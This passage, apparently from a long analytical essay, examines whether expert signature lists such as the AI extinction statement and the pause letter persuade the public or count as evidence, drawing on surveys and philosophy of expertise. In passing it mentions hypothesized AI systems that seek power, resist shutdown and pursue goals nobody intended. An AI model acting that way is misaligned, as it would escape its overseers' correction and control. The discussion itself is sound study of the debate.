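| PopSci subheading | Leading minds say we face an "extinction crisis" | "The danger is real", attributed to the signers | No |

"The danger is real" is best understood as a claim about probability that doesn't give a number. To their credit, none of these speakers used a signature list to support a specific figure.

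### Does expert opinion persuade the public?

Advocates who cite experts presumably expect this to persuade people. In 2024 AI Impacts, the research group that also recorded Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows, tested whether it does on about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated again. Ten were arguments for the risk, and the eleventh, a control, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

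Of all the arguments, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarises it as the claim that AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists are best placed to judge, and that the median members of these groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at roughly 0.4% to 5%.

One reader of the results suggested that the argument failed because respondents listened to experts who were less worried than they were. Before reading anything, respondents gave a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%, so most of them started above the highest figure in the argument. Anyone who trusted the experts therefore had a reason to lower their estimate.

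The explanation is plausible, but the ranking is shaky. With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 read each one in the main round. Across all arguments, 20% of respondents raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. For a typical argument, that means about nine people went up and seven went down, so a few people could change the order. AI Impacts described the poll as small and scrappy. The format also affected the answers, as respondents gave substantially lower starting estimates when they chose from buttons marked with ranges.

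More importantly, none of the poll's respondents saw a signature list. They read a number attributed to unnamed groups, whereas the extinction statement has famous names and no number. Someone who hears only that Hinton is worried sees no low figure that might lead them to lower their own estimate, and Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is close to or above the respondents' median. The same reader suggested testing named experts such as Hinton and Bengio, with LeCun for comparison, which would be a much better test of the lists.

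People who already follow the debate were no more persuaded by expert opinion. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was surprised that expert opinion had come out as the least compelling argument there too. Another replied that AI experts had a terrible record, had mostly dismissed human-level AI, and gave dates that shifted by 20 years when the question changed slightly.

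### Consensus messages

Psychologists have studied a related technique, mostly on climate change. They tell people what share of scientists agree on something and measure the effect. According to the "gateway belief" model, the message first corrects people's estimate of how many scientists agree, this correction changes their own beliefs about the subject, and the new beliefs increase their worry and support for action.

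Telling people that scientists agree changes their view of the consensus much more than it changes their own beliefs, worry or support for action. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, the standard climate message reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the message had a more accurate idea of the consensus than about 68% of those who didn't. The effect on beliefs about climate change was 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the effect on worry was 0.05, too small to distinguish clearly from zero. The message did not directly increase support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, did no better. Other researchers pooled experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, and also found real but small effects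 on people's beliefs.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), in *Science Communication*. In two preregistered experiments, researchers at three US universities found that consensus messages increased support for AI research and people's willingness to raise awareness. According to the abstract, the messages worked indirectly, by raising perceived consensus, which made people's beliefs about AI more favourable and made them more hopeful. But these messages were about AI that benefits society, and a message about extinction would have to produce worry instead.

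Signature lists also don't give advocates the main thing they need, which is the share of experts who agree. Climate communicators, by contrast, can truthfully say that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet.

*Learning from and about scientists* (2024), based on an experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposed that people who hear about a scientific consensus also learn something about the scientists themselves. Some people drew conclusions about the signatories of the AI lists that the advocates did not want. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told PopSci that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it "a form of bluffing". Both saw the company executives on the list as a reason to doubt it.

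### Agreement without alarm

Most Americans agree with the extinction statement when polled. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults about it on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after its release, and estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. In July, a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 70% agreed. Agreement was lower at Harvard, where about 40% of the 273 undergraduates who answered a student association's survey in 2024 agreed.

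These polls measure agreement with a sentence, and none of them compared people who saw the famous names with people who didn't, so they can't show that the signatures persuaded anyone.

Rethink Priorities offers a rough before-and-after comparison, because it asked about worry in both April and June. In April, an estimated 71% of American adults worried at most "a little bit" in daily life about harm from AI. In June, 68% did. A randomly chosen American adult in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April, barely above the 50% expected if nothing had changed. The statement had been out for only three or four days by then, so this is weak evidence that it had no effect, but worry certainly did not surge.

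The public was not dismissing the idea either. Rethink Priorities estimated that half of adults would put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 15% or more, although the most common answer was about 1%. In a later survey, the organisation asked people who disagreed with the statement to explain why. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, and many named climate change. 23% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, 22% said that it wasn't a threat yet, and only 2.9% called the worry science fiction. The dismissal that the lists were meant to answer may be much rarer among ordinary Americans than in arguments between people who follow AI. Both surveys used volunteers from an online panel, and weighting can't correct for everything that makes such volunteers unusual.

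Agreement doesn't seem to lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose when CAIS published its statement, though from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure, since a person can support a law without looking it up.

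Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages directly, on 1,063 Americans, two days before FLI released its superintelligence statement. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Of six themes, jobs ranked highest and existential risk lowest. Messages about jobs and children also worked better when they described a concrete risk than when they appealed to consensus. This is the only result here that bears directly on citing experts. The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still have some effect. The researchers work for campaigning organisations, one of which had already published research pointing towards jobs and relationships, so the result suited them. The University of Zurich reported a similar pattern from its own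 study, in which people took specific, present-day problems more seriously than abstract threats to human survival.

Warnings about AI can still reach very large audiences. Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which Fortune considered nearly identical, had 6.1 million. Leike wrote a year after the extinction statement, and when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", he got only about a million views in two days. Whatever made the difference for Coxon probably happened later in 2026, so it probably wasn't the lists making people readier to listen.

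### Arguments at greater length

People change their estimates of the risk when they hear a fuller case. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on how AI could lead to catastrophe: one frightening, one hopeful and one mixed. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers also found it less credible than the other articles, and this limited its effect. Respected names might make such a case more credible, although the experiment didn't test this. Johanna advised caution about the results because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

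*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, from a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

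The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The rise looks large partly because people chose from seven wide ranges, so the median could move only in big steps. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. The survey also included the extinction statement word for word. Agreement went from 93% to 96%, a net change of two people, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

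These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they arrived far more worried than the general public. The study had no control group. Some may have given higher numbers because they had just heard a man who co-wrote the study argue for such numbers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits.

Which people changed their estimates is more informative than how far the average moved. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten is too few to conclude much about experts, but across the whole audience, people who had heard less about the subject tended to change their estimates more.

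## When expert opinion counts as evidence

The objection that signature lists appeal to authority does not affect the existence claim, which is only about what experts think. It is a stronger objection to the credibility claim, which is that the concern deserves examination partly because of who shares it. If AI scientists' opinions are not evidence on this subject, their signatures give no one a reason to examine the concern.

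Written out, the argument that critics object to goes like this:

1. Eminent AI scientists believe that AI could cause human extinction.
2. What eminent AI scientists believe about AI is probably true.
3. Therefore AI probably could cause human extinction.

Critics mostly accept the first premise and reject the second. The crudest objection is that a claim is true or false no matter who believes it. That is true, but by the same reasoning, people shouldn't take a doctor's word about a drug. To make a better objection, critics have to explain why AI scientists are less reliable about extinction than doctors are about drugs.

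### Bias, missing mechanisms and missing track records

Experts may all share the same biases. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that an expert's word is evidence only if experts are reliable, and that under uncertainty they often do little better than novices or chance. He cites experiments in which experts made the same errors as everyone else. Physicians chose differently when the same treatment was described in terms of losses instead of gains, and philosophers judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them.

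In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) adds that a bias can affect a whole discipline. For example, researchers competing for money might habitually exaggerate their findings to outsiders. An outsider would struggle to notice, because the other experts she might ask would have the same bias.

Mizrahi's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. A physician can fall for a framing effect and still diagnose illness far better than her patients. But his point about uncertainty applies here, because the risk of human extinction from AI is extremely uncertain.

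A shared bias could also make experts worry too little. In *New Scientist*, an AI researcher recalled knowing the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assuming that colleagues "must have good reasons not to be worried". After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that their colleagues' reasons were mainly cultural and historical.

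Other critics complain that the signers never explained how extinction would happen. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, argued this in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, the week of the extinction statement. He had met many of the signers and considered them among the most reputable scientists in the field, but wrote that they had given "no tangible scenario". The CAIS website listed eight broad kinds of risk, including weapons, manipulation of the news and support for oppressive regimes. Cristianini could see how weapons might lead to extinction, but not the other seven. He found that the main worry about weapons was chemical ones, which are already banned. Andrew Ng also had difficulty seeing how AI could lead to extinction.

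This is a fair criticism of the 22-word statement, which gives a reader nothing to check. It is less fair to the signers, some of whom had described mechanisms elsewhere, as Russell had in his book *Human Compatible*. A ban on chemical weapons also does little to reassure someone worried about people who would ignore it.

The objection about track records is harder to answer. Doctors can be judged by how many of their patients recovered, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. AI Impacts raises this objection to its own argument from expert opinion. It says that most of the relevant groups have shown no skill at forecasting, and it knows of none that has shown any with speculative events more than five years away. This undermines the probability claim more than the credibility claim, because a person can spot a danger without knowing how likely it is.

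### Why deferring to experts can be rational

In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) argued that a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. She doesn't need to know the expert's reasons, and may be unable to understand them. Hardwig himself believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the evidence. Philosophers who study knowledge had long assumed that a rational person thinks for herself, but Hardwig argued that this is a romantic ideal, and that anyone who followed it consistently would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

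Scientists rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, based on an experiment that no one person could have done. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If relying on another person's word were always a fallacy, those physicists would not know their own result.

Hardwig thought a layperson could raise objections but had to let experts judge them. By that rule alone, she would have to accept Hinton's view of extinction. But Hardwig allowed her to refuse to defer if she had grounds to think an expert was biased, dishonest or giving in to pressure from colleagues. He also granted that when the best experts disagree, she can only suspend belief or choose on some nonrational basis.

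AI scientists disagree, so even this deferential theory doesn't require a layperson to believe the signers, nor does it permit her to side with LeCun. Someone who has suspended belief can't dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction, because that would mean judging the risk to be unreal.

Hardwig held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim, only evidence that the expert knows what he is talking about. Ben Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* and thinks that philosophers can accept our dependence on experts without it. Almassi's position seems simpler. If experts are more likely to believe a claim when it is true than when it is false, their belief is evidence for it, though possibly weak.

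### Walton's six questions

Douglas Walton, who studied appeals to authority for decades, thought that most of them were reasonable but "defeasible", meaning that people may accept them provisionally but must give them up if a good enough objection appears. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) describes the argument this way. If a source is an expert in a subject, the claim belongs to that subject, and the source asserts it, then the claim is plausibly true. He attaches six questions to this pattern. Logic textbooks used to list the appeal to authority as a fallacy. In Walton's view, the fallacy occurs when someone ignores these questions or uses the expert's prestige to stop others from asking them.

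Walton also specified who has the burden of proof. If a critic asks what evidence the expert has, the person citing the expert must supply some. But a critic who says that the expert is untrustworthy, or that other experts disagree, must support that claim.

The extinction statement presupposes that AI poses a real risk of human extinction. Walton's questions apply to that claim as follows.

1. *How credible is the source as an expert?* Very credible on AI, as far as the leading scientists are concerned. The argument passes if it uses only them. The signature of a climate campaigner is no evidence about AI.
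2. *Is the source an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?* Partly. The claim is about AI, but it is also about weapons, governments and the future. This is the question on which most depends.
3. *What did the source say that implies the claim?* The signers said that reducing the risk should be a global priority. That would be an odd thing to say if they thought there was no risk, so the argument passes. It would fail if the claim included a number.
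4. *Is the source personally reliable?* Critics have to give grounds for doubt, and the commercial interests of the company executives are such grounds. They have much less force against university professors, so for the professors the argument passes.
5. *Is the claim consistent with what other experts say?* No. LeCun and Ng disagree with the signers, and so did three of the five experts whom The Conversation asked in October 2025. Critics have to show the disagreement, and they easily can.
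6. *Does the source have evidence?* The statement contains none, so on its own it fails. An advocate can repair this by citing arguments that the signers have made elsewhere, but those arguments would be just as good without the names.

Under Walton's rules, one unanswered question is enough to suspend the conclusion, so the list alone doesn't justify believing that AI probably could cause extinction. But the failures on questions 5 and 6 are reasons to find out why the experts disagree and what evidence they have, and the credibility claim is that people should do this.

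Mizrahi had criticised an earlier version of this approach. Walton replied that Mizrahi reduced the argument to one premise, "an expert says so", and left out everything the questions check. Mizrahi answered that extra premises make no difference, because the scheme still assumes that experts are reliable. He is right that asking questions can't make an unreliable expert reliable, but it can help people notice when an expert is unreliable. The second and sixth questions are good ones to ask first.

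### Choosing between Hinton and LeCun

In his paper, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use when two experts contradict each other and she can't judge the subject herself. Hinton and LeCun make a good test of this evidence because they disagree about extinction and have similar careers.

Much of what experts say in their arguments is "esoteric", meaning that a layperson can't check it. But when two experts disagree, she can notice whether one keeps answering the other's objections without getting answers to his own. Goldman thought this was a fair sign of greater expertise, but warned that a polished debater can fake it.

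Hinton has hundreds of fellow signers, but a list of signers doesn't show how many experts agree with LeCun. Goldman also showed that followers who only repeat a leader's opinion add no evidence for it, however many they are.

The two men are nearly tied on credentials and other experts' assessments. They shared a Turing Award, though Hinton has since also won a Nobel Prize.

Experts' interests can bias their conclusions. Goldman cited a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Hinton left Google before he signed, while LeCun spent years at Meta. That is a reason to trust Hinton slightly more, but it has no bearing on whether LeCun's arguments are wrong.

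Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. Someone living in 2000 can't check a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that other people don't. Nobody would survive extinction to confirm that Hinton was right about it, but a layperson can still check what each man predicted about AI in the meantime.

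Goldman called his own conclusions "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to him, is more pessimistic about whether such methods reliably lead a layperson to a better-justified judgment. For Hinton and LeCun, at least, the pessimism seems warranted. None of the five methods quickly settles which of them to trust, though a reader can pursue their arguments further than the other four kinds of evidence.

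### Are the people who build AI the relevant experts?

AI scientists know better than other people how developers train AI systems, how little anyone understands of what happens inside them, and what the next systems can probably do. If the worry is that systems far more capable than humans will pursue goals nobody intended, then whether such systems are possible and whether anyone can control them are technical questions. Scientists' opinions on those questions deserve attention even if the scientists can't judge how many people would be harmed, just as an engineer's warning about a crack in a dam does even if she doesn't know how many people live downstream.

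The case against counting AI researchers' opinions as evidence about extinction is that a great deal has to go wrong in the world between an AI system behaving badly and every human dying. The main scenario involves at least five questions, and AI researchers have special knowledge of only two.

| Question | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|
| Can developers build systems far more capable than humans, and how soon? | AI researchers |
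| Would such systems pursue goals that nobody intended? | AI researchers, especially those who work on alignment |
| Could the systems get the means to kill everyone? | Biologists, and specialists in weapons and computer security |
| Would companies and governments notice in time and stop them? | Political scientists, and people who have run such institutions |
| How likely is all of this together? | Forecasters, if anyone |

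Hinton is speaking about his own field when he says that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. His estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction also requires answering the last three questions, which his Turing Award does not qualify him to do.

Walton's paper includes a case in which experts ran into this kind of trouble. In 1985 the Getty Museum paid seven million dollars for a kouros, an ancient Greek statue of a standing youth. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of its surface. He said this could happen only over many centuries, so the statue could not be a modern forgery. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same effect in a laboratory. A letter dated 1952 that supported the statue's history also turned out to have a postcode that did not exist until 1972. The museum labels the statue "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern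 forgery".

Margolis was an expert on stone, and the museum was right to take his finding seriously. But whether someone had forged the statue also depended on what forgers can do and on old paperwork, which were outside his expertise. Similarly, an AI scientist's expertise covers only part of the question of whether AI could cause human extinction, and a finding from one field can show that such a question is open without settling it.

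Advocates sometimes respond that people who study AI risk full time are the relevant experts. According to *Experts are highly concerned*, an article on AISafety.info, specialists in alignment and existential risk gave a median probability of 30% for existential disaster from misaligned AI. But many of them took up the work because they were already worried.

Some evidence supports the opposite complaint, that most AI researchers have not studied the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various concepts. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to the case for worry, but 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. A third said the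 same of the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

Goldman defines an expert on a question as someone who has many true beliefs about it and also knows the evidence and arguments. A brilliant engineer who has never come across the main argument for a danger is therefore not yet an expert on that danger, and her lack of concern is weak evidence of safety.

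But familiarity can't settle the dispute. Astrologers know the vocabulary of astrology better than astronomers do, but that isn't evidence that astrology works. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so worry may lead to familiarity rather than result from it. Field's sample was also limited. He emailed 1,090 people and about 10% answered, and most of the safety researchers among them came through a single fellowship programme. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which a sceptic could equally cite as a reason to discount their views.

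*Is there an equally high level of expert consensus*, an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI risk is not a field of study the way climate science is, so it is unclear who the experts are. Technical AI researchers may be the best choice available, but their job is to make progress on particular problems, not to forecast how AI will affect the world.

People who build AI seem to be experts on whether there is a technical problem serious enough for biologists, security specialists and governments to look at. No group is expert on the probability of extinction, including both the AI scientists who warn of it and those who say it is close to zero.

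### The same standard for both sides

People tend to apply stricter standards for expertise when they dislike what the experts think. In older discussions on LessWrong, some people who warned about AI risk discounted AI researchers who saw little risk, because those researchers worked on "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and human-level AI seemed to them a different subject. One commenter, however, applied the rule in both directions, and said it would have mattered only slightly if the same researchers had acknowledged a risk.

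Hinton and Bengio spent most of their careers on systems that were narrow in this sense, so anyone who used that argument then and cites their signatures now has to explain what changed. A reasonable explanation is that today's general-purpose systems grew out of neural networks, which Hinton and Bengio were already studying. LeCun was studying them too, so this explanation makes him as relevant an expert as they are.

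Critics also appeal to experts' credentials to argue the opposite. MacDonald, who counted eight unconcerned experts against two concerned ones, listed the sceptics' citation counts as evidence of their expertise, the lowest of which was 246. If citations measure expertise, the comparison favours CAIS, which could count the two most cited computer scientists in the world among its signatories.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* appealed to an expert more carefully. The article criticised a large survey of AI researchers by citing Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who had read the questions and declined to answer. He thought their wording promoted the idea of an existential threat. This argument is about the wording, so it would be just as good if a student made it. Dietterich's credentials give readers a reason to consider the argument, and the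 credibility claim is only that the signers' credentials do the same for their view.

Ng also named commentators who shared his doubts, including Chris Manning and the investor Marc Andreessen. But he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", especially because he highly respected some of the people who were worried. He planned to speak with people who might explain how AI could cause extinction and to report what he learned. Ng remained a sceptic but accepted the credibility claim, partly because of who had signed.

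A simple precaution is to decide what makes someone an expert before looking at what they believe. If prizes for neural network research count, the experts include Hinton and Bengio, who have warned of the risk, and LeCun, who has dismissed it. Disqualifying people who work at AI companies would exclude Sam Altman's signature along with the reassurances of any sceptic who works at one. Most such rules leave experts on both sides.

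### What signatures add once someone knows the arguments

The argument from expert opinion that AI Impacts tested on the public relies on median risk estimates from unnamed AI researchers, forecasters and others, which are often about 0.4% to 5%. It has two advantages over a signature list. It draws on several kinds of expert, so it doesn't rely on AI scientists alone for every question, and it uses medians, so nobody can make the case by citing only the most frightened people.

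The counterargument about forecasting skill still applies. But if none of these groups can forecast such events, their low estimates are as doubtful as their high ones, and there is as much reason to distrust a figure of zero as a figure of 5%.

Some people reply that signatures are mainly useful to newcomers deciding what to examine. A newcomer can't investigate every alarming claim she meets, so it makes sense to put one near the top of her list if hundreds of AI scientists call it a global priority. Once she has read the arguments, learning that the scientists believe them gives her little new information. Mizrahi argues more generally that if there is evidence for a claim apart from the expert's word, people can "cut the middleman" and go straight to it.

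That is mostly right, but it assumes that she can judge the arguments well. Hardwig would say that on technical points she often can't, and that her assessment deserves less trust than an expert's. Even experts adjust their estimates to account for each other's opinions. According to another AISafety.info article, *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?*, Hinton personally thinks the risk is over 50%, but he gives a lower figure because other people are more optimistic. He has weighed the arguments carefully and still thinks his colleagues may have noticed something he missed. His public estimate therefore includes some of their opinions, and a reader who averages it with theirs counts those opinions twice.

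### Who has to argue what

Critics often say that the burden of proof lies with the people who predict disaster. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down an argument of this kind by Andreessen. He says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and implicitly assumes that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary. He also says that such claims are untestable and contradictory, because they involve an AI clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough for a bug to derail it. He concludes that the claims are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

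Expert signatures can't settle whether it is contradictory to say that a system could be very capable and still pursue the wrong goal. That takes an explanation, which has to be judged on its merits. The demand for extraordinary proof is a good reason not to believe in the danger yet, but a poor reason not to investigate it, because nobody can find proof without looking. Whether a claim is extraordinary also depends on what people already know. If many of those who know the technology best find the claim plausible, that is some reason to doubt that it is as extraordinary as a claim of alien abduction.

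How much an advocate has to show depends on the claim. To establish that the concern deserves consideration, an advocate has to show only that informed people hold it for reasons a critic could examine. The extinction statement and its signers' published work are enough for that. Anyone who still wants to dismiss the concern without considering it needs a reason, such as evidence that the signers were insincere or had no relevant knowledge, and calling it "science fiction" does not provide one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stays close to this standard when it says that expert estimates mean the scenarios deserve "serious attention rather than dismissal as science fiction". The estimates it lists range from effectively zero to 99.9%, so they are nearly useless as a measurement, but they do show that the matter is unsettled. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of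 Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes too far when it cites the signatures, among other evidence, for a "broad consensus in the field" that the threat is significant.

The credibility claim is modest enough that someone can accept it and still think people overstate the risks. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

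Once a critic has agreed to listen because of who signed, the names add little more. Cristianini is right that the people who predict extinction then have to explain how it would happen. If the critic asks why a capable system couldn't simply be switched off, and an advocate answers that Hinton and Bengio have signed, the advocate commits the fallacy that Walton described.

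## What a signature reveals about the signer's beliefs

At least one person who signed the extinction statement didn't believe in the risk it names. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed in May 2023 and was surprised by the headlines that followed. Later that week he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought AI was about as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he had understood the statement to mean the same.

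His reading is hard to reconcile with a sentence about "the risk of extinction from AI", but an advocate who counts him among the experts who fear extinction is wrong about his beliefs. Most signers presumably took the word "extinction" literally, so a signature is still good evidence that someone thinks the risk is real, though weak evidence of any more specific belief.

### What the sentence leaves out

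The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so one signer may expect the danger within five years and another in the next century. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can sign even if she thinks runaway AI is nonsense, and so can someone who fears runaway AI but dismisses the virus scenario.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about priority, not likelihood. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* wrongly said that the signers thought AI had "as much of a possibility to cause extinction" as the other two. Even the comparison of priorities is loose, because "alongside" doesn't mean "equal to". In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Dan Hendrycks called for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing nuclear risks, which was more definite than anything the signers had agreed to.

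Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths (the chance multiplied by the number who would die). *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic as 50 to 100 million, so a signer with the lower estimate can sincerely say that AI belongs on the same list as pandemics. At 50%, the expected toll is four billion.

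These two people might even agree on how much a remedy is worth. Suppose the one at 1% thinks a big international programme would halve the risk to 0.5%, while the one at 50% thinks the same programme would reduce it only to 49.5%. Each of them expects the programme to save 40 million lives on average.

A signature rules out some beliefs about the risk. At a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which few people would call a global priority. But whether someone signs depends on their values as well as their estimate. Someone who also counts the future people who would never be born might sign even at one in a million.

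Signers' published views on the risk differ widely. In the week of the statement, Schneier put it at effectively zero. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics and AI safety laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gave no figure. He told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) on 31 May, that AI had progressed too fast for anyone to have calculated the threats, which he said ranged from near-term effects on minority groups to catastrophe later on. Hinton's estimates range from the 10% he gave the BBC to the figure of over 50% on AISafety.info, but the dated ones are from 2026, more than three years after he signed, so they don't show what he believed at the time.

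### Vaguer texts attract more names

An organiser who wants a long list has a reason to leave the probability of extinction out of the statement. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 30 put the risk at practically zero, 40 at 1%, 20 at 10% and 10 at 50%. Everyone at 1% or more considers the risk a priority, and all of them sign any statement they agree with. The organiser can choose between three drafts.

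| Draft | Signatures | What a reader can infer about each signer |
|---|---|---|
| "Reducing the risk should be a global priority" | 70 | An estimate of at least 1% |
| "The risk is at least 10%" | 30 | An estimate of at least 10% |
| "The risk is at least 50%" | 10 | An estimate of at least 50% |

The first draft produces the most impressive list, but 40 of its 70 signers put the risk at only 1%. A reader who assumed that a typical signer believed in a 10% risk would be wrong about most of them. The cut-off in the table comes from the text, but a real reader can't work it out that way, because nobody knows how large a risk each signer considers a priority.

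In principle, organisers could learn more from each signature by asking people to sign a longer, more specific statement. The pause letter of March 2023 was such a statement, but many of its early signers turned out to disagree with large parts of it.

### Why people signed the pause letter

In the weeks after the pause letter came out, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early signers why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to the first hundred signers whose email addresses were public, and to nearly every early signer with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails asking for half-hour interviews, and offered two online forms to people who had less time. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives,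 and the interviewees came from five continents.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research company, doubted that any signer expected one. Some thought a pause was the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. An anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

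All the signers the students heard from thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and they signed to get somebody to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry in Vancouver, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators because, he said, they would make a difference and a thousand signatures would not. Others were thinking of the public. Baeza-Yates had noticed who the main signers were and expected the letter to have an impact. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he weighed up the text and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

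The signers worried mostly about the present or the near future. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs, and several talked about misinformation, fraud, people becoming attached to chatbots, or power collecting in a few companies. According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and wouldn't say whether it was coming. The programmer James Koppel, by contrast, worried most about existential risk and argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

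The policy a person supports reveals little about their estimate of the risk. Koppel, for example, would forbid the technology at a 1% risk, while someone else might put the risk at 10% and want to continue with better safeguards.

The finding about the apocalypse is easy to overstate, because a person who doesn't envision an event may still think it has a 5% chance of happening. Rosman, for example, spoke of a possible future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right", and he worried that malicious people could use AI to make poisons that kill large numbers of people. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was concerned that a system will optimise the goal its designers specified instead of the one they wanted, with consequences nobody can predict. Many extinction scenarios involve this technical problem, though Barto didn't make that connection in the interview.

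The study was also only a term paper. The students seldom report how many people held a view, and the comment about the apocalyptic scenario comes from one anonymous respondent. The sample includes only people who chose to reply. Signers who agreed with the whole letter had less to explain and may have ignored the email, so the sample may exaggerate the disagreement. But people who had signed carelessly may have been too embarrassed to answer. The quotations are probably fair, because the interviewees read and approved what the students wrote about them.

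Even with those limits, the study shows that signing a long letter can mean much less than agreeing with it. Vardi's signature is not good evidence that he wanted a pause.

### How far this applies to the extinction statement

Signers of the extinction statement had less room to do what Vardi did. The pause letter had a request, a set of reasons and a list of policies, and a signer could dislike most of them and still support the general message. It also didn't contain the word "extinction", so people who thought extinction absurd could sign it in good conscience. The extinction statement was a single sentence, so someone who disagreed with its main point had nothing else in it to support.

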